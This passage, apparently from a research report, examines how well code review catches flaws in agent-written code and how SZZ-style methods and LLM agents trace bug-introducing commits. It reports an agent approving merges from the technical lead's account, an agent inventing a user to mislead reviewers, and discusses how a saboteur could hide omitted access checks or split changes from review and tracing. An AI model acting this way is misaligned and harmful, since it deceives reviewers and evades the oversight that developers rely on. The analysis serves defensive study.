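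A formal approval may not show that a person looked at the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead and agents produced most of the code. From 3 October 2026, the company required every change to be approved from an account other than its author's. All 263 merges into the main version over the next two weeks, excluding automatic updates, met this requirement. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

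The agent sometimes passed on Manji's decision and sometimes made its own. Manji kept no record of which, and GitHub displays both as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. In 57 of the 71 merges, the change also carried signs that an agent had helped write it. Anyone who calculated a human miss rate from GitHub's records would count all 71 as reviews by a person.

The company's two other engineers approved the remaining merges, but one of them also relied on agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews. That engineer checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. Manji points out that someone who works this way may miss the same problems the agents miss, because checking a list of findings does not reveal what is missing from it.

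### What AI reviewers find

If agents do much of the reviewing, the miss rate depends on how well they review. Duma and colleagues counted the agents' comments but didn't judge whether the comments were right, and Manji doesn't report how many flaws the startup's review agents caught or missed.

The experiments by Sun and colleagues on copied vulnerabilities give a partial answer. When asked to check their own vulnerable code, the models failed to name the exact flaw about 30% of the time. That is lower than most of the miss rates in the human experiments, but the flaws and the code were different, and the question prompted the models to look for a bug. The test included only vulnerable code, so it did not measure false alarms.

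False alarms matter because most pull requests contain no serious flaw. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests do, and an AI reviewer catches 70% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It will raise 14 correct alarms and 98 false ones, a precision of about 0.13. A maintainer who investigates all 112 will find 14 flaws with far less work than reading 1,000 requests. But after seeing seven false alarms for every real one, the maintainer may well start to dismiss alarms, including the correct ones.

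Research that Duma and colleagues summarise suggests that AI reviewers can save manual effort, but can also add comments without making reviews faster, and developers have to work out which suggestions to believe. They also report that automated reviewers handle simple changes more reliably than changes that depend on the wider program. If that still holds for current models, AI reviewers would be weakest on the types of flaw that people missed most often in Chromium OS.

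### Attention and volume

Supporters of human review can point out that one attentive person may be enough to stop an attack. In the July incident, Sinan Can Demir stopped one by running the suspicious code as well as reading it.

Both engineers at Manji's startup also said that review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One found a test that had passed the automatic checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. The other said that review added little when it meant reading the diff alone, "like a model would".

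This kind of review takes time, and agents have left reviewers with less of it. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery that people will still have to assess the extra volume of AI-written code even if its quality improves, and that many of the projects receiving it have little money. Each request may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a growing concern among developers that generating a contribution now takes much less effort than reviewing it.

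It is less clear how much a heavier load raises the miss rate. At Mozilla, Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers with more requests waiting were more likely to approve a change that later needed a fix. The effect was statistically significant but small. Across the whole project, going from an empty queue to ten waiting requests raised the predicted chance of a faulty approval by only a few percentage points, and their models explained less than a fifth of the variation. Human contributors filled Mozilla's queues in 2013, so the relationship may not hold when agents fill them.

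The size of a change may matter more. At Mozilla, larger changes were more likely to pass review with a bug, and in Chromium OS, the number of directories a change touched was the best predictor of whether reviewers would miss a security flaw. In Kraishan's data, the median request from Claude Code changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans and between 61 and 96 for the other four agents. Claude Code's requests also waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours, although review records existed for only some of each agent's requests.

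More experienced reviewers do not reliably catch more bugs. At Mozilla they let fewer bugs through, but in Chromium OS they were more likely to miss a security flaw. The experienced Chromium OS reviewers may have been given harder changes, or too many changes to review.

The team at Manji's startup handled a growing volume of changes without obviously becoming careless. Its merges rose from 45 to 129 a week over the period, and the share of requests on which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 2.7% to 5.2%. The company tightened its review rules at the same time, so the increase doesn't prove that people were reading more closely. They clearly divided the work differently, though. People left most of the reading to agents but kept the final decision on many changes, and they may have left the decision on some others to agents too.

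### Accidental and deliberate flaws

None of these studies measured how often reviewers miss sabotage. The field studies did not separate deliberate flaws from accidental ones. In the experiments, the researchers planted flaws meant to resemble common mistakes, but did not try to make them as hard as possible for reviewers to notice.

Reviewers can miss sabotage more often than ordinary mistakes because a saboteur can choose which diff to submit, even though identical diffs will be missed equally often whatever the intent behind them. Many ordinary mistakes, such as calls to dangerous functions, are easy to catch, which lowers the overall miss rate. A saboteur who knows the research would avoid those and instead remove an access check, preferably as part of a large change that touches many directories. In the Chromium OS sample, reviewers missed 42% of the flaws overall but 88% of those in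 access control. These percentages are not true miss rates, but the gap between them shows how much a saboteur might gain by choosing the type of flaw.

A saboteur can also mislead the reviewer, as the agent in the July incident tried to do with its invented user.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A planted flaw, unlike an accidental one, usually has to be useful to someone, and that can require extra code that looks out of place. The malware in the July pull request, for example, had no good reason to be in a bug fix. Once a reviewer catches a deliberate flaw, the project is also likely to re-examine everything else from the same source, which it would hardly do after an ordinary mistake.

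The experiments suggest that suspicion helps most with flaws that are easy to recognise. A warning led nearly half of the people who had missed the SQL injection to find it, but only about one in seven of those who had missed the range check. Participants also didn't have to stay suspicious for months, whereas a maintainer guarding against sabotage would.

Code review probably misses a capable saboteur's flaws more often than accidental ones, because the saboteur can choose where to put them. It may miss a clumsy saboteur's flaws less often if they require adding a whole program. The capable saboteur is also harder to trace, because a flaw such as a missing access check doesn't hinder honest users, and developers may never fix it.

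## How SZZ works and what counts as the commit that introduced a bug

Tracing begins after developers fix a bug that got past review. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, automated the search for the commit that introduced the bug, which Priya did by hand with `git blame`. Their method works when the fix undoes the change that introduced the bug. Many fixes don't, and for some of them it is hard to say even in principle which commit is responsible.

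### The 2005 algorithm

The algorithm has five steps.

1. Find the fix commits. The program searches each commit message for a number that might identify a bug report. A link scores up to two points for the message, for instance if it has the form "bug 53784" and contains a word such as "fixed". It scores up to four more for agreement with the bug database, for instance if developers marked that bug as fixed or assigned it to the commit's author. The program keeps a link that has two database points, or one of each kind. The message "Updated copyrights to 2004" scores nothing, although a bug report number 2004 exists.
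2. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed. A diff shows a changed line as a deletion and an addition, so these are the lines with a minus sign.
3. Blame those lines in the version just before the fix. The 2005 program used a command in CVS, an older system for recording changes, and modern versions use `git blame`, as *AgentSZZ* (2026) explains.
4. Discard any commit that is newer than the bug report, since it can't have caused a failure that somebody had already reported.
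5. Report the remaining commits as bug-introducing.

Step 1 misses many bugs. Śliwerski and colleagues could link a commit to only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse, a programming tool, and 55% of those in Mozilla.

Step 4 can also go wrong. Developers sometimes fix a bug badly and then have to correct the fix, and they often file both commits under the original bug report. The first fix is then newer than the report, even though it caused the problem that the second one fixes. The 2005 algorithm allowed for this by keeping a candidate newer than the report if it was itself a fix or a plausible cause of another bug. Many later versions discard all candidates newer than the report. *The Ghost Commit Problem When Identifying Fix-Inducing Changes* (Rezk, Kamei and McIntosh, 2021) applied this date check and several other filters to 14 Apache projects. The filters removed every candidate for 0.35%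 to 14.49% of fixes, depending on the project, most often because of the date check.

### A success and a failure

The history of Priya's invented file, with a few of Tom's commits added, looks like this:

| Date | Commit | Author | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 3f9a1c27 | Priya | Writes `get_reading`, with the full bounds check on line 6 |
| 14 April | 5c20aa91 | Tom | Adds a function further down that deletes old readings |
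| 18 June | b71e04d9 | Agent | Removes the upper limit from line 6 |
| 9 July | e48d7f30 | Tom | Speeds up the function that deletes old readings |
| 21 August | 90b6c1fe | Priya | Restores the upper limit on line 6 |

A user reported the crash on 20 August as bug 212, and Priya's commit message begins "Fix bug 212", so SZZ recognises her commit as the fix. The fix deletes one line, `if (i >= 0)`, which `git blame` attributes to b71e04d9. That commit is two months older than the bug report, so it passes the date check and SZZ reports it as the commit that introduced the bug. SZZ ignores Tom's July commit, which is more recent and changed the same file, because it did not touch line 6.

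Now suppose that Tom also tidied `get_reading` on 9 July by adding braces, which are optional here:

```
-    if (i >= 0)
+    if (i >= 0) {
         value = log->items[i];
+    }
```

The program behaves as it did before. But Tom is now the last person to have changed the line with the faulty check, so when Priya repairs it in August, `git blame` prints his commit, e48d7f30. That commit is also older than the bug report, so SZZ reports it. Because of a pair of braces, the list now contains Tom's harmless commit instead of the agent's.

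### How the variants look past harmless changes

*Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2006) addressed this failure with a version of SZZ now called AG-SZZ, after its annotation graph. The graph links each line in each version of a file to the line it came from in the previous version. When the latest change to a line affected only its formatting, AG-SZZ can follow the links further back, which here would take it past Tom's braces to the agent's commit. AG-SZZ also ignores comments and blank lines in the fix. If Priya had corrected a comment while restoring the check, the original algorithm would have traced the comment too and identified the commit that last changed it as a source of the bug.

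On two Java projects, the automatic refinements removed between 36% and 48% of the changes the original algorithm reported. Kim and colleagues counted all the removed changes as false positives, but they had no independent record of which changes had introduced the bugs. The figures therefore show how much the two versions' results differ, and only suggest how much better the newer version is.

AG-SZZ could still stop at a commit that changed no code. da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2017) describe this problem in *A Framework for Evaluating the Results of the SZZ Approach*. They found it in projects that used Subversion, where copying code to a new branch is itself a commit. The copy is identical to the original, so the annotation graph had no changes from which to build links, and the search ended at the copy. Their version, MA-SZZ, adds the missing links so that the search can continue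 through branch copies, merges and changes to a file's properties, which they collectively call meta-changes.

Ignoring formatting would not help if Tom had renamed `i` to `index` in July, because the text of line 6 would really have changed. Renaming is a kind of refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. RA-SZZ, a variant by Neto and colleagues, uses separate software to recognise refactoring and ignore it. That software works only for Java, so it would not help with Priya's C code. *How Bugs Are Born* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, 2020) reports that Neto's team found refactoring accounted for 6.5% of the lines SZZ blamed.

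Even after this filtering, a fix that changes several lines may leave several candidates. R-SZZ keeps only the most recent and L-SZZ only the largest, so both can miss real errors, as an example by da Costa and colleagues shows. In a cinema's program, commit 1 wrongly excludes 18-year-olds from a film, and commit 2 gives a 20% discount that should be 30%. Commit 3 copies the code to another branch, and commit 4 fixes both errors. AG-SZZ wrongly reports commit 3, while MA-SZZ correctly reports commits 1 and 2. L-SZZ reports only commit 1, and R-SZZ reports only commit 2.

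V-SZZ is meant for security flaws, which are often as old as the code that contains them, so it traces every line back to its earliest version. *V-SZZ* (Bao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program for passing messages between systems, that let attackers create files in directories of their choice. The faulty line was supposed to clean up file names. SZZ traced the flaw to the last commit that changed the line, which had made the filter stricter, but earlier versions were already vulnerable. Two earlier commits had touched the line. The first wrote it and introduced the flaw, and the second only changed its formatting.

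That is the wrong place to look if the line was originally correct. For C code, V-SZZ treats two lines as versions of the same line if their text is at least 75% similar. Suppose the agent had changed `i < log->count` to `i <= log->count`, which allows an index one past the end of the list. Because the lines are almost identical, V-SZZ would skip the agent's change and trace the bug to Priya's correct line from February. R-SZZ would get this case right but the ActiveMQ case wrong. Someone who doesn't yet know how a bug arose has no sure way to choose between the two methods.

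### Three definitions of the introducer

Each of these examples has a right answer, which the algorithm either finds or misses. For other bugs, the answer depends on how "introduced" is defined, and the literature has at least three definitions.

Śliwerski and colleagues looked for "a change that later gets undone by a fix". Under this last-change rule, the commit that introduced a bug is the one that last changed the code the fix replaces. The rule is easy to automate, but it assumes that developers repair a bug where it arose.

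Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues instead ask when the program first had the bug. They imagine a "perfect test" that can run on any past version and fails only if the bug is present. The test judges each version by the requirements at the time and runs it with the outside software the project used then. They would run the test on older and older versions, starting just before the fix, for as long as it keeps failing. The oldest commit in this unbroken run of failures is the first-failing change. It is also the bug-introducing commit if its own code made the test fail. If the test began to fail because the requirements or some outside software changed, the bug has no introducing commit, and the researchers call it extrinsic.

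Nobody can build such a test for every bug, so the researchers used bug reports, review discussions and the code to reason about what the test would show. They did this for 116 bugs in Nova (part of the cloud system OpenStack) and the search engine ElasticSearch.

| Result | Nova (57 bugs) | ElasticSearch (59 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the introducing commit | 60% | 64% |
| Sure that one exists, but could not find it | 7% | 12% |
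| Extrinsic, so no introducing commit | 21% | 9% |
| Could not decide | 12% | 15% |

Although they read carefully and had the whole history, they could identify the introducing commit for fewer than two-thirds of the bugs. They were not developers on either project, and a developer might have settled some of the doubtful cases.

This first-failure rule allows at most one introducer per bug. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) counts every commit whose change was necessary for the failure, including earlier commits that were harmless until a later one was added. Risse and Böhme's wording is looser still, requiring only that a commit "contributed" to the bug.

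### Missing checks and latent faults

Suppose Priya had written `get_reading` in February without a bounds check, and her August fix adds one on a new line. The fix deletes nothing, so SZZ has no deleted line to trace and the last-change rule identifies no commit. The first-failure rule identifies Priya's February commit as the introducer, because according to the comment above the function, it was supposed to return -1 for a reading that does not exist, and it never did. The necessary-commit rule identifies the same commit.

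If the agent had instead deleted a check that was on its own line, as in the variation in the first section, SZZ would again find nothing, but the other two rules would identify the agent's commit.

In the Apache projects that Rezk and colleagues studied, between 5.66% and 11.72% of fixes only added lines, and nearly half of the 142 such fixes they examined closely added a missing check. Between 1.05% and 4.60% of all commits only removed lines. SZZ can never identify one of these commits as the source of a bug, because the commit adds no lines to trace back to it.

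Some variants try to trace added lines through the code around them. A-SZZ, by Sahal and Tosun, blames every line in the surrounding block. Rezk and colleagues blame other lines that use the same variables as the added line. When they checked samples by hand, 75% of the commits found through variables could plausibly have caused the bug, compared with 36% of those found through the surrounding block. But both methods can only blame lines that still exist, so neither can find a commit that only deleted a check.

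A latent fault does no harm until something else changes. Suppose the function has no check and its comment says only "Return reading number i". In February, the only code that calls it loops through the list, so it never passes a number that has no reading. In June, the agent adds a search box that passes the function whatever number a user types, and in August the program crashes when someone types a number that has no reading.

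Under the necessary-commit rule, both Priya's commit and the agent's introduced the bug. Under the first-failure rule, only the agent's did, because in February nothing required the function to handle bad numbers. If the comment had specified a return value of -1, as it did in the original example, the function would have been faulty from the start, and the first-failure rule would identify Priya's commit instead. The wording of one comment can therefore determine whether the bug is attributed to the agent. The result of the last-change rule depends on how Priya fixes the bug, not on the comment. The rule identifies the agent's commit if she rewrites the search box's call, and no commit if she only adds a check to the function.

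A trigger can be far from the code it affects. *AgenticSZZ* (2026) gives the example of a commit that changes a configuration setting and exposes a bug in a different part of the system. Running blame on the repaired lines would then lead to a commit older than the one that triggered the failure.

### Shared causes and outside causes

Two changes that would each be harmless alone can also cause a bug together. Suppose both the function and the code that calls it check the upper limit. In May, Tom removes the check from the calling code because the function already enforces the limit. In June, the agent removes the check from the function because the calling code used to enforce the limit, and now nothing does.

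Under the necessary-commit rule, both commits introduced the bug. Under the first-failure rule, only the agent's did, but it would have been only Tom's if they had made the same changes in the opposite order. Under the last-change rule, the answer depends on where Priya restores the limit. SZZ reports the agent's commit if she rewrites the line in the function, and Tom's if she rewrites the line in the calling code. Developers often have such a choice about where to fix a bug, and Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues cite a finding by Murphy-Hill and colleagues that many of the factors behind it are not technical.

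Some bugs come from outside the project. ElasticSearch once downloaded plugins through GitHub's API. About seven months after developers wrote that code, GitHub changed the API and the downloads stopped working. The last-change rule blames the commit that added the download code, which had worked as intended until then. Under the first-failure rule, no commit introduced the bug. The next commit to ElasticSearch was the first to fail the test, but only because it came after GitHub's change. No commit to the project contained a mistake, so SZZBench's scoring would also allow the correct answer to be empty. SZZ has no step for recognising outside causes, so if an agent writes a lot of code that depends on outside services, SZZ may blame the agent for changes to those services.

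### Copies, reverts and rebases

When someone copies faulty code into a new file and a developer later repairs the copy, `git blame` normally identifies the commit that made the copy. Higo and colleagues call this commit the direct introducer and distinguish it from the origin, the commit that first wrote the faulty code. The first-failure rule also selects the direct introducer if only the new file can cause the failure. The direct introducer is the natural choice for judging an agent, since the agent decided to use that code. Finding the insecure examples that agents imitate, like those in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, requires tracing the code to its origin.

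A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Suppose Tom replaces the agent's faulty line in July, decides the new code is too slow, and reverts his change. The faulty line returns, and `git blame` attributes it to Tom's revert. *A comprehensive evaluation of SZZ Variants through a developer-informed oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2023) treats reverts as noise and introduces a variant that discards them. Discarding them raised precision by about one percentage point without lowering recall.

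Whether it is right to discard the revert depends on whether Tom's replacement had the same fault. If it did, the failures go back unbroken to June, and under the first-failure rule the agent's commit introduced the bug. If the replacement was sound, the revert reintroduced the bug. The revert then counts as the source under the first-failure rule, while both the revert and the agent's commit count under the necessary-commit rule.

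Rebasing moves a series of commits to a new starting point by replacing them with copies that have new IDs. All three rules then point to a copy, because the project's main history no longer contains the originals. If developers also squash an agent's commits and their own into one while rebasing, SZZ may identify the right commit, but the main history won't show whose changes caused the bug.

### SZZBench

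Real projects mix these conditions together, so a tool's overall score does not explain its mistakes. Higo and colleagues built 279 small Git histories to separate them, each with a declared answer. They then ran four SZZ tools in nine configurations. In most cases, a configuration passed only if it named every introducing commit and no others. Precision and recall in this table come from pooling the commits in all the histories:

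| Configuration | Histories passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 156 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| AG-SZZ | 161 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| MA-SZZ | 161 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| L-SZZ | 153 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| R-SZZ | 156 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| PyDriller | 161 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SZZ Unleashed, one step back | 156 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| SZZ Unleashed, three steps back | 28 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Original SZZ, tracing symbols instead of lines | 164 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

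The researchers also scored some deliberately naive rules. One rule, which always names the second commit in a history without looking at the code, passed 160 histories. It probably does well because many of the histories start with sound code and break it in the next commit. That pattern would not help in a real project with thousands of commits. The rule and the real tools also succeeded on partly different histories. PyDriller passed 161, but only 97 of them were among the rule's 160. The total is therefore a poor measure of what a tool can do.

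None of the nine configurations passed any of the 17 histories about omissions and deletions. For the 14 of these in which the fix only added code, no configuration named any commit.

Bugs introduced by several commits were nearly as hard to trace. In 46 histories, one fix had two or three introducing commits, and the researchers had designed these histories so that no naive rule could pass. Tracing individual symbols passed 11 of them, and no configuration passed the other 35. L-SZZ and R-SZZ could not pass any because each names only one commit per fix.

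Tracing symbols instead of whole lines helps when two commits each contributed part of a faulty line, because it can attribute each part to the commit that added it. But it can fail when a fix only adds symbols, because there is no old symbol to trace. One fix changed `return locked;` to `return !locked;`. A tool that compares whole lines treats this as a deletion and an addition, so it can trace the deleted line, but a tool that compares symbols finds only an added exclamation mark. Tracing symbols succeeded on 31 histories where the original SZZ had failed, but lost 23 that the original had traced correctly.

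When SZZ Unleashed followed each line three steps back, it passed only 28 histories but had the highest recall in the table. It usually found the right commits but also listed wrong ones. An auditor who plans to read every suspicious commit may prefer it to a configuration that passed 161 histories.

SZZBench can't show how accurate these tools are on real projects, or how common each difficulty is. Higo and colleagues didn't test any tracing methods that use language models, although Risse and Böhme found such methods more accurate than SZZ on real fixes.

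### Omissions and split changes in sabotage

Missing checks are hard to trace as well as hard to catch in review. The hypothetical calculation in the first section assumed that tracing finds the right commit for 80% of all fixes, but SZZ's rate is close to zero for fixes that only add a check. An agent that habitually leaves out access checks, whether through carelessness or malice, could therefore have almost none of these bugs traced to it, even if developers had found and fixed every one.

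When SZZ finds no candidate, a team at least knows that the fix has no traced source and can investigate it by hand. In the Apache projects, this would have meant investigating roughly one fix in every 9 to 18.

Split changes are worse in this respect, because SZZ returns a plausible answer with no sign that it is incomplete. If a saboteur writes one half of a harmful combination and an honest colleague unknowingly completes it, only the colleague's commit counts as introducing the bug under the first-failure rule. Under the necessary-commit rule both commits count, but so does sound work that a harmful change merely relied on, so appearing once on such a list is weak evidence against anyone. An agent that repeatedly wrote one half of such combinations could still stand out, but only in records that list every necessary commit for each bug.

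## How accurately fixes can be traced

Unlike SZZBench's small histories, a real project's history doesn't come with declared answers. To measure accuracy on real bugs, researchers need an oracle, a set of bugs for which somebody has decided which commit introduced each one.

### Where the answers come from

The largest oracle comes from the developers of the Linux kernel. Since October 2013 they have marked bug fixes with a line that begins "Fixes:" and gives the ID and title of the commit that introduced the bug. Reviewers see this line along with the rest of the change. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, collected 76,046 of these fixes and checked the marks in a random sample of 383. In 81% of the sample, the named commit clearly caused the bug. In 4% it had only added the function in which the bug later appeared, and in 2% the researchers could see no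 connection to the bug. They could not judge another 7% because they did not know the kernel well enough.

These labels cover a single project, written in C, whose developers have unusually strict habits. They also leave out any bug whose fixer could not identify its source. Some developers may use `git blame` to find the commit they name, which would make SZZ look more accurate than it is.

Rosa and colleagues looked for similar statements across GitHub, such as "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". They searched 19.6 million commits with language-processing software, checked the results by hand and kept 1,930 fixes from 1,625 projects. This oracle is far more varied than the Linux one, but it contains only about one in 10,000 of the commits searched. Developers may also be more likely to write such messages when the cause is easy to identify.

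Researchers built a third oracle by manually collecting and verifying the causes of 333 bugs in seven Apache projects. This work is slow, so such oracles stay small. Lyu and colleagues also point out that researchers who don't develop a project can misjudge its history.

A wrong label lowers the score of a method that finds the true cause and raises the score of one that makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the label.

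### What the rules achieve

The table shows how the main rule-based methods performed on the Linux oracle. The first three columns of figures come from Lyu and colleagues, who used all 76,046 fixes, and the last from Risse and Böhme, who used a sample of 200.

| Method | Precision, all fixes | Recall, all fixes | F1, all fixes | F1, sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
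| AG-SZZ | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| L-SZZ | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| R-SZZ | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The later variants barely improve on the original. R-SZZ leads by two points on the full set, mainly because it returns only one commit per fix and 96% of the Linux fixes have only one bug-introducing commit. On the sample of 200, none of the variants matches the original.

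For someone who wants to hold agents responsible, the precision is more worrying than the recall, because on average fewer than half of the commits that the original SZZ identifies for a fix actually introduced the bug. Its recall of 58% is also well below the 80% assumed in the first section's invented example. At that recall, about 12 of the 50 harmful changes that got past review would be attributed to the agent, instead of 16.

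Lyu and colleagues sorted the 76,046 fixes by what happened when they ran the original SZZ:

| Result | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| SZZ found every bug-introducing commit | 57.7% |
| SZZ found some of them | 1.3% |
| Missed: the fix deletes no lines | 17.5% |
| Missed: the bug-introducing commit added no lines | 0.5% |
| Missed: the cause is further back in the history of a changed line | 4.1% |
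| Missed: the cause is elsewhere in the history of the same function | 6.6% |
| Missed: the cause is elsewhere in the history of the same file | 5.2% |
| Missed: the cause is only in other files | 7.2% |

More than 13% of the bug-introducing commits share no file with the fix. In one case, a developer changed a constant that several files shared, so each file had to convert its units. The developer overlooked one file, and the later fix added the conversion there. The history of that file therefore does not contain the commit that caused the bug.

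*AgenticSZZ* (2026, first titled *Beyond Blame*) reports similar results for 2,272 bug-introducing commits from all three oracles. Running blame on the lines that the fix changed finds 57.2% of them. Another 10.3% are older than the commits that blame finds, and 17.7% are more recent. For 14.1% there are no changed lines to blame, and the remaining 0.7% are on parallel branches.

Any method that only chooses among the commits blame returns will therefore miss more than 40% of the causes. Two decades of better filters made so little difference because a filter can remove wrong candidates but can't add a missing cause.

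### Letting an agent search

The first methods to use language models closely followed SZZ. LLM4SZZ (Tang et al., 2025) has a language model either pick out the most important statements in the fix or judge whether each candidate commit introduced the bug. It scored 0.64 on the sample of 200 Linux fixes. When Risse and Böhme replaced its small default model, GPT-4o mini, with the much more capable Claude Opus 4.5, the score rose only to 0.65.

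Risse and Böhme then let the model look for candidates itself. Their SZZ-Agent runs Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works in two stages.

1. It runs ordinary SZZ. The agent reads the message and diff of the fix and of each candidate, then selects the earliest commit that introduced the bug, or none of them.
2. If the first stage produces no answer, the program collects every commit in the history of the files that the fix changed. It picks one halfway through, and the agent reads the code as it stood at that point, compares it with the versions just before and just after the fix, and judges whether the bug was already there. Each judgement rules out half of the remaining commits. Once no more than 33 are left, the agent chooses among them directly.

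The second stage works like `git bisect`, but uses the agent's judgement instead of a test. It can therefore handle old bugs that nobody can reproduce any more and fixes that only add lines.

SZZ-Agent scored 0.77 on the Linux sample. The researchers varied the point at which the agent stops halving the list and found that the halving was unnecessary. The agent did just as well, at lower cost, when it received the whole list at once.

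This led to a second method, Simple-SZZ-Agent, which uses neither SZZ nor halving. It puts the diffs and messages of every commit in the changed files' history into a folder and asks the agent to find the commit that introduced the bug.

The folder can hold more than a thousand commits, and the agent reads only a few of them. It searches the folder for a short piece of text from the fix, typically about 21 characters long, and examines the matches. In one case, the fix deleted nothing and only gave the function `smc_ib_is_sg_need_sync` a missing null-pointer check. The agent searched for the function's name and found the commit that had created it. Agents can therefore often trace missing checks that SZZ cannot.

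These are the F1 scores on all three oracles, with the GitHub one divided by programming language:

| Method | Linux | GitHub, C and C++ | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Simple-SZZ-Agent's recall is 0.81 on Linux, so the 80% in the invented example is realistic for that project but too high for Apache, where recall is 0.60.

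A model might score well because the answers were in its training data. To test this, Risse and Böhme collected 100 Linux fixes published after Opus 4.5's training data ended. SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 on them, so its accuracy did not come simply from memorized labels. The bug-introducing commits were often older, though, and may still have been in the training data. Risse and Böhme leave open how well the method would work on a project entirely new to the model.

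Another test on the same 100 fixes showed what information SZZ-Agent depends on. The agent scored 0.77 with the fix's message but not its diff, and 0.73 with the diff but not the message. With neither, it scored 0.48, below the 0.56 of the original SZZ, which has access to the deleted lines. The agent evidently needs either a description of the bug or the code change that fixed it. On a project with uninformative fix messages, it would probably lose several points of accuracy but keep most of it.

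Simple-SZZ-Agent gave 13 wrong answers on these fixes. In four cases, the cause was in a file that the fix had not touched, so the right commit was not in the folder. In five others, the agent reasoned badly or chose a commit close to the right one. Three more may be due to errors in the labels, and the researchers could not explain the last one.

Distance within a file also affects accuracy. Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.89 on the Linux sample when the fix and the bug-introducing commit changed the same function, and 0.75 when they did not. The gap was wider on Apache, where it scored 0.76 and 0.47.

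### Searching beyond the repaired files

*AgentSZZ* describes an agent that can search beyond the files the fix changed. It has five tools, each based on a standard Git command. They show which commit last changed a line (blame), display a commit, find commits that added or removed a given piece of text, follow the history of one function, and search the whole project as it stood at a given time. The instructions recommend starting with blame, then trying the broader searches if it fails. The agent has up to 15 turns and usually needs about six.

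On 1,500 Linux fixes, AgentSZZ scored 0.75 and LLM4SZZ scored 0.59. These scores pool all the commits, so they are not directly comparable with Risse and Böhme's averages. AgentSZZ's lead was largest on the hardest cases. It found 43% of the bug-introducing commits when the cause was outside the history of the repaired files, compared with 16% for LLM4SZZ, and 64% when the fix only added lines, compared with 40% for LLM4SZZ.

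More than half of the cross-file causes still remain undiscovered. *AgenticSZZ* has a similar limit, although its agent searches a map of the commits, files and functions around the fix. The fixes whose causes were elsewhere in the history account for 637 of the oracle's bug-introducing commits. AgenticSZZ found a correct commit for 125 of these fixes, compared with 36 for LLM4SZZ.

AgentSZZ's mistakes are also hard to spot. An analysis of 50 of them found that the agent usually chose a plausible commit close to the right one, and that it reported high confidence in 40 cases. An investigator who acted only on high-confidence answers would still blame some commits that didn't introduce the bug.

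When a method names a commit close to the right one, the seriousness of the error depends on the purpose of the trace. A security team that wants to know which versions contain a flaw may still get the right answer if the method names another commit from the same afternoon, because no release came out between the two. But an investigator counting one agent's failures would blame the flaw on whoever wrote the neighbouring commit.

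None of these scores specifically measures how well agents trace security flaws, because the oracles mix them with other bugs. Risse and Böhme tested V-SZZ, the variant for security flaws, which traces a bug to the earliest commit in a changed line's history. On the mixed Linux sample it scored 0.49, five points below the original SZZ. Lyu and colleagues found 3,115 fixes in which the cause was further back in a changed line's history than the commit SZZ named. The cause was the earliest commit in nearly half of these cases, and in most of the others it was only one step further back than SZZ's choice.

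### An agent without a method

Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, removed the remaining guidance by asking Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, to find the commit that introduced a bug without suggesting how. They gave it a Git repository that ended at the fix, together with the fix's message and diff. The agent attempted each of 79 Java fixes from Rosa and colleagues' oracle three times.

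Kondo and colleagues also cleaned the messages more thoroughly than earlier studies had. Those studies had removed the ID of the commit that caused the bug, but they found that 32 of the 79 messages contained other clues, such as a description of that commit, its author or its date. Earlier scores on this oracle may therefore be somewhat too high.

Claude Code scored 0.771. Simple-SZZ-Agent came second with 0.696 and AgentSZZ third with 0.685, both using the same model. The best rule-based method, R-SZZ, scored 0.500.

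On its own, the agent rarely used blame, which made up 1.3% of its Git commands. In about 80% of attempts, it first looked through the history and then opened individual commits, often choosing those whose messages suggested they could have caused the problem. When the researchers deleted every commit message from the repositories, the agent issued a third more commands but scored almost as well, at 0.751.

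*AgentSZZ* had reached the opposite conclusion about guidance, that specialised tools were indispensable, after a general-purpose agent with free use of the command line scored below 0.3 on every dataset. That agent used GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model than Sonnet 5. Restrictions that help a weaker model may limit a stronger one. In three of the six cases that Claude Code solved and Simple-SZZ-Agent did not, the right commit was missing from the folder that Simple-SZZ-Agent had to search.

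### From 0.771 to 0.938

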